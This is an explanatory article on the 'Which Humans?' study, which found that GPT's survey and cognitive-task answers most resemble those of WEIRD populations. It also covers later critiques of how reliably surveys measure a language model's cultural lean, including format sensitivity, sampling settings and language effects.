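# "Which Humans?": the claim that large language models have a WEIRD psychology

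## WEIRD societies and the tests that set them apart

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave survey questions and psychological tests to one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its answers came closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Critics have since asked whether a questionnaire can reveal anything stable about a model. People who accept the finding disagree about its cause and about whether it is a fault. The term WEIRD, the tests and the standard of comparison all come from earlier research on humans.

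### The 2010 argument

The label "WEIRD" dates from *The weirdest people in the world?*, a 2010 review of the behavioural sciences by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan. They argued that psychologists, economists and cognitive scientists draw nearly all their participants from a small part of humanity and then describe the results as facts about "people". They added that these participants are a poor basis for generalizing because they often fall at the far end of the range when researchers test other populations as well. This matters to the argument because a narrow sample from the middle of the range would mislead much less.

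The sampling figures came from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who reviewed six leading American journals for the years 2003 to 2007. He found that 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population. In the main social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. According to Henrich and colleagues, a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

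Samples have changed a little since then. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count on the same six journals for 2014 to 2018 and found that the American share of samples had fallen to a little over 60%. Other English-speaking countries and Western Europe made up most of the difference, while Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most people live, supplied 4 to 5%. For 2024, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) put the American share at 59% in six leading journals. The American share also depends on the journals chosen. In the British journals that *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* covers, only 17.7% of participants came from the United States, but 67.6% still came from Western countries, and 13.1% of the studies gave no country.

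The most startling example in the 2010 review of how WEIRD people differ is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the fins at their ends. When researchers tested people in 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before they judged the two equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion.

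The differences that matter for language models are mostly social. According to Atari and colleagues, people in WEIRD societies tend to be more individualistic and readier to trust strangers, and they conform less, defer less to authority and show less loyalty to their local group. The evidence on conformity comes largely from one experiment, in which a participant answers a question about what they see after hearing several actors give an obviously wrong answer. A meta-analysis covering 17 societies found that people in Western ones conformed less. To test how people treat strangers, researchers use a game in which one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner who cannot refuse. Across 15 societies, American adults gave away the most on average, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia gave.

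These are differences between averages, and Henrich and colleagues expected a full accounting to find many similarities between populations too. They deliberately left personal values out of their review because everybody already expected values to vary from place to place, and they wanted to study traits that researchers had assumed were universal. The best-known test of GPT, however, is a survey of values.

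### Three instruments

That survey is the World Values Survey (WVS), which measures the attitudes of representative national samples in a new wave every few years. Its seventh wave ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. The survey covers adults in private households, and interviewers mostly question them face to face at home, though some countries also use post, telephone or the web. The questions cover religion, family, gender, trust, migration, politics, economics and other topics. For example, respondents say how important family is in their lives, how often they attend religious services, and whether their country should give priority to order, prices, free speech or a greater public say. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues had answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

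The WVS shows large and fairly orderly differences between countries. The best-known summary is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places each country on two axes. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes the first axis as running from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions. These findings are based on what people tell an interviewer, which may not match what they do.

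The triad task measures thinking style more than opinion. A participant sees three items and picks the two that go together. Given *shampoo*, *hair* and *beard*, some people pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category. Psychologists call this analytic thinking. Others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair, which is called holistic thinking. Neither answer is wrong. In one comparison that Henrich and colleagues review, Chinese participants tended to pair a pencil with a notebook, while Americans tended to pair the notebook with a magazine. Mapuche farmers in Chile and Sangu farmers in Tanzania gave more holistic answers than the Chinese participants did.

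Every healthy adult can think both analytically and holistically, so the task measures habit rather than ability. Thinking habits also vary within countries. In southeastern Michigan, for example, working-class people thought more holistically than middle-class people. The samples are also weaker than those of the WVS. The human data that Atari and colleagues compiled cover 31 populations, and all but the Mapuche did the task on a website, yourmorals.org, whose visitors may not resemble their compatriots.

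The self-description task dates from 1954. Participants complete ten or twenty sentences that begin "I am...", and researchers sort the endings into personal attributes, such as "hard-working", and roles or relationships, such as "the eldest daughter". Australians, Americans, Canadians and Swedes mostly describe their traits and attitudes. Maasai and Samburu herders, Cook Islanders, Malaysians, Native Americans and East Asians give more roles and relationships. The 2010 review treats this as part of a wider contrast between an independent and an interdependent sense of self, which is also linked to how much people value personal choice and standing out.

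### Cultural distance

A standing objection to the WEIRD label is that it encourages researchers to sort societies into two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The non-WEIRD group makes little sense, because Japan, Egypt and the Hadza have almost nothing in common except that psychologists rarely study them. The WEIRD group is not clearly defined either, since the five adjectives come in degrees and a society can be rich without being Western. Henrich and colleagues had warned that their contrasts did not describe a single continuum, but the label has become better known than the warning.

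One reply is to drop the boxes and measure how far apart two populations are. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a statistic for this from genetics, the fixation index. Geneticists use it to express how much of the variation in a gene lies between two populations, as opposed to within them. Here survey questions take the place of genes, and answers take the place of gene variants. For a single question,

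distance = (*H*total − *H*within) / *H*total

where *H*total is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and *H*within is the same chance for two people from the same population. Suppose two thirds of one country say yes to a question and two thirds of an equally large country say no. Two people from the combined population then disagree half the time, and two people from the same country disagree four times in nine. The distance comes to 0.11. Identical populations score 0, and populations that are each unanimous on opposite sides score 1. The overall figure is the average across all the questions.

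Because the method compares whole distributions of answers, it can separate a divided country from a moderate one even where the two have the same average. With the United States as the reference point, it gives results like these:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
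| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The broad order is what one would guess, but the details call for caution in reading the scale as a measure of WEIRDness. Singapore is closer to the United States than Britain is. Sweden, which is about as Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic as any country, is as far from the United States as Japan is, and farther than Zambia. Two countries at the same distance from the United States also need not resemble each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from both the United States and China, yet they are 0.261 apart. The measure therefore resolves the complaint about dichotomies, but it resolves the complaint about lumping only if researchers compare countries pair by pair, because ranking them by distance from the United States alone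 reduces many kinds of difference to one dimension.

Muthukrishna and colleagues computed these cultural distances from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves of the WVS, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. They left out demographic questions, and they merged shades of agreement ("very important" with "rather important") so that national habits of answering strongly or mildly would not be counted as differences in belief. If a model's answers to the seventh wave resemble those of Americans, its resemblance to other countries will tend to fall as their cultural distance from the United States grows, because both measures come from much the same questionnaire. A correlation between the two shows how regular that decline is, but it is not a second, independent line of evidence.

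The scale correlates with some measures outside the survey. Countries further from the United States have fewer voluntary blood donors per head (a correlation of −0.50) and score lower on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's widely used individualism index (−0.51). Distance from China predicts far fewer of the traits that psychologists have measured around the world. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Americans may really be psychological outliers, or Western researchers may have spent decades measuring the ways other people seemed unusual to them. The second explanation could also apply to the triad and self-description tasks, which researchers have used largely to contrast the West with other places.

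### How a model could come by a cultural lean

Developers build a language model in two stages, and either could skew its answers. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent manner. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant using example answers, ratings of rival answers and written principles. Atari and colleagues point to a likely source of skew in each stage. The pretraining text comes disproportionately from people who can read, are online and write in English. Post-training depends on judgements of what is harmful or offensive, which differ between societies. It could also move a model away from every human population, because real people say hateful things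 and developers train models not to. Testing a finished chatbot cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

### "Human-level", and which humans

By 2023, comparisons between models and "humans" were common. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as showing "human-level performance" on certain professional and academic tests, and a group led by the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck used similar words. The economist John Horton proposed treating language models as *Homo silicus*, simulated people whom economists could give preferences and information and then observe. An earlier study had reported that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, resembled human samples in its personality and values. Some social scientists, including groups led by Danica Dillion and Igor Grossmann, discussed whether models could replace human research participants.

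Atari and colleagues gathered these statements and objected that none specified which populations the comparison covered. The objection is weaker for professional exams, where a model's score can be compared with the scores of people who sat the same exam, and their values hardly matter. It is much harder to dismiss when a model is supposed to stand in for people. A laboratory that replaces its undergraduates with a chatbot may keep the sampling problem described in 2010 but stop noticing it, because a student can at least report a nationality. Atari and colleagues therefore asked "which humans?" and tested GPT with the WVS, the triad task and a version of the "I am..." task.

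## The case that GPT answers like WEIRD people

Atari and colleagues compared GPT with respondents to the World Values Survey by treating the model as one more country. They asked it the survey's questions through OpenAI's API and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national sample would give. After cleaning the data, they could compare GPT with people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

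### Where GPT lands among the nations

"Which Humans?" first uses hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar countries, then joins the resulting groups until all the countries form a single tree. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and next closest to a group containing Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the countries farthest away. The paper then splits the survey questions into six sets, on topics such as trust, happiness and economic values, and finds similar patterns. GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

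This list differs somewhat from a list of the countries closest to the United States. On the distance scale of Muthukrishna and colleagues, Andorra is as far from the United States as Japan is, while Singapore, which is among the closest, does not appear among GPT's nearest neighbours. The exact order is also uncertain, so the broad grouping is more reliable than any single neighbour. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an article based on an interview with Atari, lists the closest countries as Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and leaves out both the United States and Uruguay.

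The researchers mapped the countries using multidimensional scaling, which places them on a flat page so that the distances between them match the distances in the full data as closely as possible. As a check, they ran a principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of questions on which countries differ most. The two methods gave very similar results, but this may not mean much, because the researchers used straight-line distances, and the classical version of multidimensional scaling produces the same map as a principal components analysis when it starts from those.

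The check also found that GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth components. A two-dimensional map that places GPT among Western countries leaves these out and shows only the first two, which captured 34.3% of the variation in the data. GPT's responses can be closest to those of Western countries and still be far from them. Atari and colleagues report in their abstract both that GPT's responses are an outlier compared with human data and that they most resemble those of WEIRD people. Readers who remember only the second finding may picture GPT as a typical Westerner, which the data do not support.

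### One respondent asked a thousand times

The 1,000 answers per question also need careful reading, because they do not come from 1,000 respondents. For each possible next word, a language model computes a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, the sum runs over all possible words, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only possible words are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 0. The model produces "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. A thousand draws at a temperature of 1 will give about 880 yeses, and more draws will only make the estimate of the 88% more exact.

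In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) compared this repeated prompting to asking the same participant a question over and over. They listed the 2023 study, which three of them (Atari, Xue and Park) had worked on, among those that had used it. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about morality 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. GPT's variance was 43 to 121 times smaller than the human variance, depending on the area of morality, even at the settings that produce the most varied answers. GPT's answers also did not reproduce the relationships found in people, whose concern for one area of morality, such as loyalty, goes with concern for certain others.

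This lack of variety does not invalidate the comparison with 65 nations, which uses averages, but it does change what the outlier result means. A country's average blends many opinions, which pulls it towards the middle of the scale. On a yes-or-no question, one person scores 0 or 1, while a whole country might score 0.6. Almost any individual with definite views would therefore sit some way from every national average, including their own country's. If 1,000 draws amount to one respondent, some of GPT's distance from human populations may come from comparing that one respondent with averages over thousands. A fairer comparison would plot individual Americans, Germans and Pakistanis on the map beside GPT to see whether it still stands out.

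### The main correlation

People usually quote the study's correlation of −.70, which Atari and colleagues calculated in two steps. They first measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating GPT's answers with that nation's average answers across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

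An invented example shows what this measure picks up. Suppose a survey has four questions, each scored from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average gap from the model | Correlation with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Country A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
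| Country B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
| Country C | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Country C gets a perfect score even though it disagrees with the model on every question and its answers are twice as far from the model's as country A's are. This happens because a correlation first subtracts each list's own average, which removes differences in overall level and leaves only the pattern of the answers. The model's average is 0.55 and country C's is 0.35. After subtraction, both lists are +0.35, −0.35, +0.15, −0.15.

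Ignoring the level can be useful because populations differ in how readily they agree with statements or choose high numbers, whatever the question. A correlation removes a habit of that kind if it affects all the answers equally, but it also removes real differences in level. Because the measure uses averages, it also can't distinguish a divided country from a moderate one, as the fixation index can. Other measures would give different results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that two common ways of scoring the gap between models and human respondents agreed only moderately.

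In the second step, the researchers correlated each nation's similarity score with its cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. The correlation was −.70, meaning that GPT tends to resemble a population less as that distance grows. Distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = .49).

The result held up in two statistical checks. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme countries, was −.72. Neighbouring countries also tend to answer alike, so the 49 nations provide less evidence than 49 independent observations would. In a model that allowed for this, the relationship was still clear (slope −0.90, standard error 0.16).

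Both measures rest on WVS answers, and neither check removes that overlap. Any country whose answers resemble Americans', such as Canada, would therefore probably pass the same test. The same figure for a few real countries would help readers judge whether −.70 is high or low. The test also cannot show that GPT resembles Americans in particular. When Muthukrishna and colleagues rebuilt their scale around other countries, the Canadian version correlated .94 with the American one, and the British version .83.

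A third set of figures is better evidence, although Atari and colleagues present it as one more robustness check. They found that GPT's resemblance to each nation correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, at .85 with the logarithm of national income per person (GDP), and at .69 with the share of the population using the internet. None of these measures comes from the WVS, so none of the correlations is built in. In these data, the development index and national income each predict a country's resemblance to GPT better than its cultural closeness to the United States does. The comparison is rough, because the cultural distance scale does not cover every nation and development is related to culture. Still, it suggests that "rich" and "educated" may describe the skew at least as well as "Western", and better than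 "American".

"Which Humans?" is hard to assess further because its documentation is incomplete. Henrich's website still lists the paper, by Atari and colleagues, as a 2023 preprint with no journal. The copy there refers to a Methods section and Supplementary Materials but contains neither, and its main text calls the model that took the survey only "GPT". It therefore doesn't give the model's version, the temperature or the wording of the survey prompts. In a table of similar studies, Libovický puts a question mark beside this study's sampling method and lists 100 samples, while the preprint reports 1,000.

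The missing details could affect the similarity scores. The survey mixes scales of different lengths, and a question with ten answers will usually have a higher average than a question with four. If the researchers correlated raw answers, every nation would look similar to GPT for that reason alone. Putting the questions on a common scale first, as they did for the clustering, would avoid this problem.

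### Thinking style and the "average person"

Atari and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT's performance on "cognitive psychological tasks" most resembles that of WEIRD people, and that the resemblance declines as populations become less WEIRD (−.70). That figure comes from the survey of values. In the body of the paper, they call the survey questions attitudinal and use the triad task because they want a cognitive test. Quoting −.70 as a finding about how GPT reasons therefore repeats an error in the abstract.

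In the triad task, the researchers gave GPT 20 sets of three words and asked which two in each set were "most closely related". They reworded the human version slightly so that GPT could answer it. They ran the task 1,100 times because early trials had shown that some runs might not yield a valid answer. Among the 31 human populations, GPT's average was closest to those of the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, all of which lean towards analytic pairings. This result is separate from the survey result and agrees with it, which counts in the study's favour.

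Twenty triads are a narrow basis for the researchers' conclusion that language models "process information in a rather WEIRD fashion". In people, pairing objects by category goes with other habits, such as ways of viewing a scene or explaining behaviour. The triads cannot show whether a model shares those habits, and later work gives reason to doubt that it does. According to *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), a wider set of tests, including similar triads, often found "holistic" traits in American models.

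Within a country, people's scores vary with politics as well as class. Talhelm, in *Liberals are WEIRDer than Conservatives*, reports that American liberals make fewer holistic pairings than American conservatives do. A model's analytic score could reflect the views or education of the people whose writing it was trained on as much as their nationality.

In the third test, the researchers asked GPT to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves," with each answer starting with "I am...". They again ran the prompt 1,100 times. As they had predicted, the answers were mostly personal characteristics, like those from WEIRD samples, with few roles and relationships.

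The problem with the comparison is that the human participants described themselves, while GPT described an average person. Nobody asked Kenyans or Americans what an average person would say, so there is no human baseline for the question GPT answered. The prompt was also in English and named no country, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean an average English speaker. The scoring is debatable too, since the researchers' example of a personal characteristic, "I am a football player", could also count as a role in a group.

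The stated aim of "Which Humans?" was to find out how GPT pictures human beings, and asking it about the average person suits that aim. But the paper's discussion also lists self-concept among the areas in which models "inherit a WEIRD psychology", and GPT's description of somebody else is weak evidence that its own self-concept is WEIRD.

Later work supports the more modest reading. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a test in which models answered survey questions as a "typical person" and their answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. Atari has since helped to test how models estimate the moral values of named countries, in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which UMass Amherst (2026) announced in March. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models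 overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. Atari told MacAndrew that models get the values of the United States, Belgium or Germany mostly right and those of Egypt and Turkey wrong in systematic ways. A model could make these mistakes about other people regardless of the values its own answers express.

### "WEIRD in, WEIRD out"

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when bad data produce bad results. Atari and colleagues adapt the saying to "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". By the input they mean mainly the training text. To show how many people that text is likely to miss, they cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access as of 2023. The least developed countries were also the least connected.

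"Which Humans?" attributes the skew to training data from WEIRD populations, "most likely" in its discussion but only "possibly" in its conclusion. "Possibly" fits the evidence better, because the study did not compare models with different training data, or the same model before and after human feedback.

"Which Humans?" comes closest to testing the cause of the resemblance with its correlation for internet use, which was the weakest of the three development figures. If internet access were the main channel, one might expect it to predict resemblance to GPT better than income does. This is only a hint, because the share of a population that is online is weak evidence of how much text that population writes, or in which language. Experiments that vary the training data or the feedback can separate the possible causes much better.

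Atari and colleagues expected that larger models would not necessarily be less WEIRD, because adding more text from the same sources would not change the mix. They also doubted that prompting in other languages would help, citing a 2023 study by Shreya Havaldar and colleagues in which multilingual models reflected Western norms even when the prompts were not in English.

According to MacAndrew, the team later repeated its analysis with newer models and with the survey questions in Spanish, and the results stayed largely the same. This partly answers the complaint that the original study tested one model family in one language, although MacAndrew's article gives no figures and does not name the models. Spanish is also a weak test, because it is spoken in Spain and in Uruguay, which was one of the two countries closest to GPT in the original results. Amharic or Urdu would have been a stronger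 test, since Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the farthest.

The researchers were sure that the skew matters, and wrote that what models say about morals, social issues and politics "would likely sound bizarre and outlandish to billions of people" in less WEIRD societies. This is a guess, because the study measured distances between sets of answers and did not show GPT's answers to anyone in those societies. People regularly read opinions they do not share without finding them outlandish, and a polite chatbot may seem less foreign than its survey answers suggest.

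As its main remedy, "Which Humans?" proposes that companies draw training text from more populations and recruit a wider range of people to label data and rate answers. The researchers are warier of trying to diversify a model after training, because "diversity" means different things in different places. In some countries it brings race and ethnicity to mind, while in others, where most people share an ethnic background, it may have more to do with differences between city and countryside. A developer who corrected a model using an American idea of diversity could end up adding another American assumption to it.

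In the interview with MacAndrew, Atari also advised people in industry to be "allergic to the term human" and to compare a model with particular populations, such as those of Western liberal democracies.

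## The case that surveys do not reveal a model's culture

Comparing a model with particular populations, as Atari advises, only makes sense if the model's answers are consistent. Someone who tells an interviewer that family is very important will usually say so again when the options come in a different order. Several groups of researchers have found that language models often change their answers in response to changes like this, and some conclude that a model's apparent culture comes largely from how people ask the questions.

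### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the WVS and Pew Research surveys that people in 15 countries had already answered. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. Neither change should affect the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A study that finds a model closer to Germany than to Japan might therefore have found the opposite with the options reversed.

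Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also got inconsistent answers when they reordered the options. They found that models resembled human populations more closely when allowed to answer freely. Without seeing the prompts that Atari and colleagues used, readers cannot tell how much this problem affected GPT's position.

There are two replies. First, the figure of 0.114 describes people who all answered in one format. Khan and colleagues did not reverse the options for people, whose answers also depend on format, so they have no human figure to compare with the models' shifts. Second, a model that favours whichever option comes first will move all its answers in the same direction, and the correlations that Atari and colleagues used ignore a uniform shift. Irregular shifts affect the correlations more, but they should lower GPT's resemblance to every country, so they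 don't obviously explain why GPT resembles Canadians more than Pakistanis.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term styles by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved the preference about hierarchy by only 0.015. It made no significant difference to the preference between individualism and collectivism, which is closest to the WEIRD question. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach did change that preference, with an effect of 0.29. Some preferences are evidently much steadier than others, so it is misleading to call them all "unstable".

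Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it for every pair among 11 countries. They take this as a sign that the forced choice had created the preference. The neutral option may instead conceal a preference, since a model that has learned to avoid offence would choose it whatever its other tendencies. The experiment shows that the question format can change the result, but not which format better reflects how the model behaves elsewhere.

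Critics also object that researchers test a model on a few topics and then describe its culture as a whole. To check whether a few topics are enough, Khan and colleagues used a 24-question survey covering Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They had the models answer as people from 65 countries, sorted the countries into groups using all six dimensions, and then repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups hardly better than chance. With more, the match rose above 0.8 on an index where 1 means identical groups.

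Real human data showed much the same pattern, so this is a problem with short questionnaires in general. It is a reason to trust a study with 262 variables more than one with ten questions. However, the improvement is partly automatic, because a set of five dimensions already contains most of the full set it is compared with.

Khan and colleagues also found that persona prompts worked badly. When they told models to answer as citizens of particular countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimized prompts cut this to 1.94. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with chatbots, but less of one for "Which Humans?", whose survey result concerns GPT's default answers. It also fits that paper's finding that GPT is an outlier among human populations.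 Khan and colleagues say their work does not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before testing and deliberately try to break their own results.

### Matching the averages without matching the people

GPT-3.5's answers to questions about morality did not correlate with one another the way people's do, and the same can happen with a survey of values. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match a country's average on both questions and still not reproduce the correlation between them.

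Libovický devised a measure of this, the self-correlation distance. For a human population, he calculates the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions across respondents. For a model, he treats each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent and does the same. He then compares the two sets of correlations:

distance = √ Σ (*r*model − *r*people)²

The sum runs over all pairs of questions. If two answers correlate at .3 among Americans and at .8 across a model's runs, that pair contributes (.8 − .3)² = .25. The size of the total has no meaning by itself, so he compares it with the distances between real populations.

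Those distances ranged from 0.64, between China and Iran, to 0.95, between the United States and Iran. Mistral, a small French model, was 1.62 from the United States, although its average answers were about as close to the American averages as another Western country's. Its answers were too consistent with one another, as if each run simulated a single type of person. The other three models he tested, all of similar size, also fell outside the human range.

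This matters most when researchers want to simulate survey respondents, because a simulated sample with the right averages could still be wrong about which opinions go together. It does not overturn Atari and colleagues' comparison of averages. The measure may also exaggerate the rigidity, because each run was a single conversation, and seeing its earlier answers could by itself make the model's later ones more consistent.

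Libovický's other results are a bigger problem for survey studies. When Mistral reasoned step by step, its mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022 if the software sampled its words at random and 0.188 if the software always chose the most probable word. The largest difference between any two of the countries he compared, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Changing one setting thus took the model from being about as close to American averages as similar countries are to being much farther from them than Iran is. He recommends drawing about 100 samples. Most earlier studies drew between one and ten, though Atari and colleagues drew 1,000.

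### A noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to work out how much of a model's answer is noise. They started from a 2024 study in which Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map using ten survey questions. Nguyen and Ahmad put the same questions to 12 models and compared them with 88 countries. They used 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in phrases such as "average person" or "typical human being". For each model and question they calculated

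noise-to-signal ratio = (σ*seed* + σ*prompt*) / σ*culture*

Here σ*seed* is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, and σ*prompt* is the standard deviation over the 30 versions. The denominator, σ*culture*, is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the average answers typically differ between models.

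Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 gave a usable ratio, and 49 of those (42%) were above 1. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. The formula adds the two kinds of noise together, which overstates their combined effect and raises the ratios if they are independent. But the researchers could not fully measure the random variation of the commercial models, so those models' ratios are probably too low.

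Changes of tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the gaps between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. These changes were mostly modest, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, but they are large enough to make a single published score misleading.

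Despite this noise, the ten models that could be placed on the map all fell in its self-expressive half. This is because the ratio's denominator is called "culture" but measures disagreement between models. Suppose that on a ten-point question all the models average between 8 and 9.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that one model varies by 0.3 between runs and 0.4 between wordings. Its ratio is 1.4, a clear failure. But if the countries' averages run from 2 to 9, the models' shared lean is still obvious. Models fail this test more easily when their answers are closer together. A high ratio therefore weakens the claim that all the models lean the same way much less than it weakens claims that one model is more Western than another.

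The map coordinates support this. Mistral-7B scored 3.66 on the self-expression axis, so even a shift of 2.41 straight towards survival values would have left it on the same side. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression. The models did not agree on the other axis, where six came out on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The direction of the skew therefore survives the measurement critique, mainly on the self-expression axis, but a model's exact position does not, nor does a ranking of models that differ by a unit or two.

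Refusals also leave gaps in the data. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused the one about national pride, so neither has a position on the map. These questions are important for separating countries, and models trained to avoid controversy are especially likely to refuse them. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the results noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the question became the noisiest of the ten. Restoring the survey's wording cut its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

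Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the shared lean on their map largely to the survey itself, since every model answered the same ten questions in English. Other researchers have tested whether the language makes a difference.

### Does a model change culture with the language?

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 responses per language on each measure. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese. Dolan (2026) describes several of the tasks in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In Chinese, the models chose pairs of circles with more overlap to represent a person and their family or colleagues. They also attributed more of people's behaviour to circumstances, and were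 more likely to reject the logically valid argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science. The difference also appeared in advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT leaned towards an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. When the researchers told the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the answers moved close to those given in Chinese.

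Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that most of these tasks had only 4 to 12 items. Asking four questions a hundred times measures a model's answers to those four precisely, but gives little evidence about how it would answer others. Sun and Wang tested eight models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items in each main task. In their largest experiment, with 60 scenarios, the difference between languages was *d* = 0.045. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) When the models explained people's behaviour, language made a significant difference for three of the eight. GPT and ERNIE scored slightly lower in Chinese (0.19 and 0.17), while Qwen scored higher (0.54). In the logic task, no model showed a language effect.

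These results are weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues than they look. Lu's team had not released its test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own, and some differ in substance. Their largest experiment replaces three scales of collectivism, but its sample item is about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better in time. In their sample prompt, they told models not to make assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background. In the task about explaining behaviour, they asked for the answers of an "average Chinese person", apparently in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that an instruction like this makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so both sides would predict a small difference there. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish Sun and Wang's criticism.

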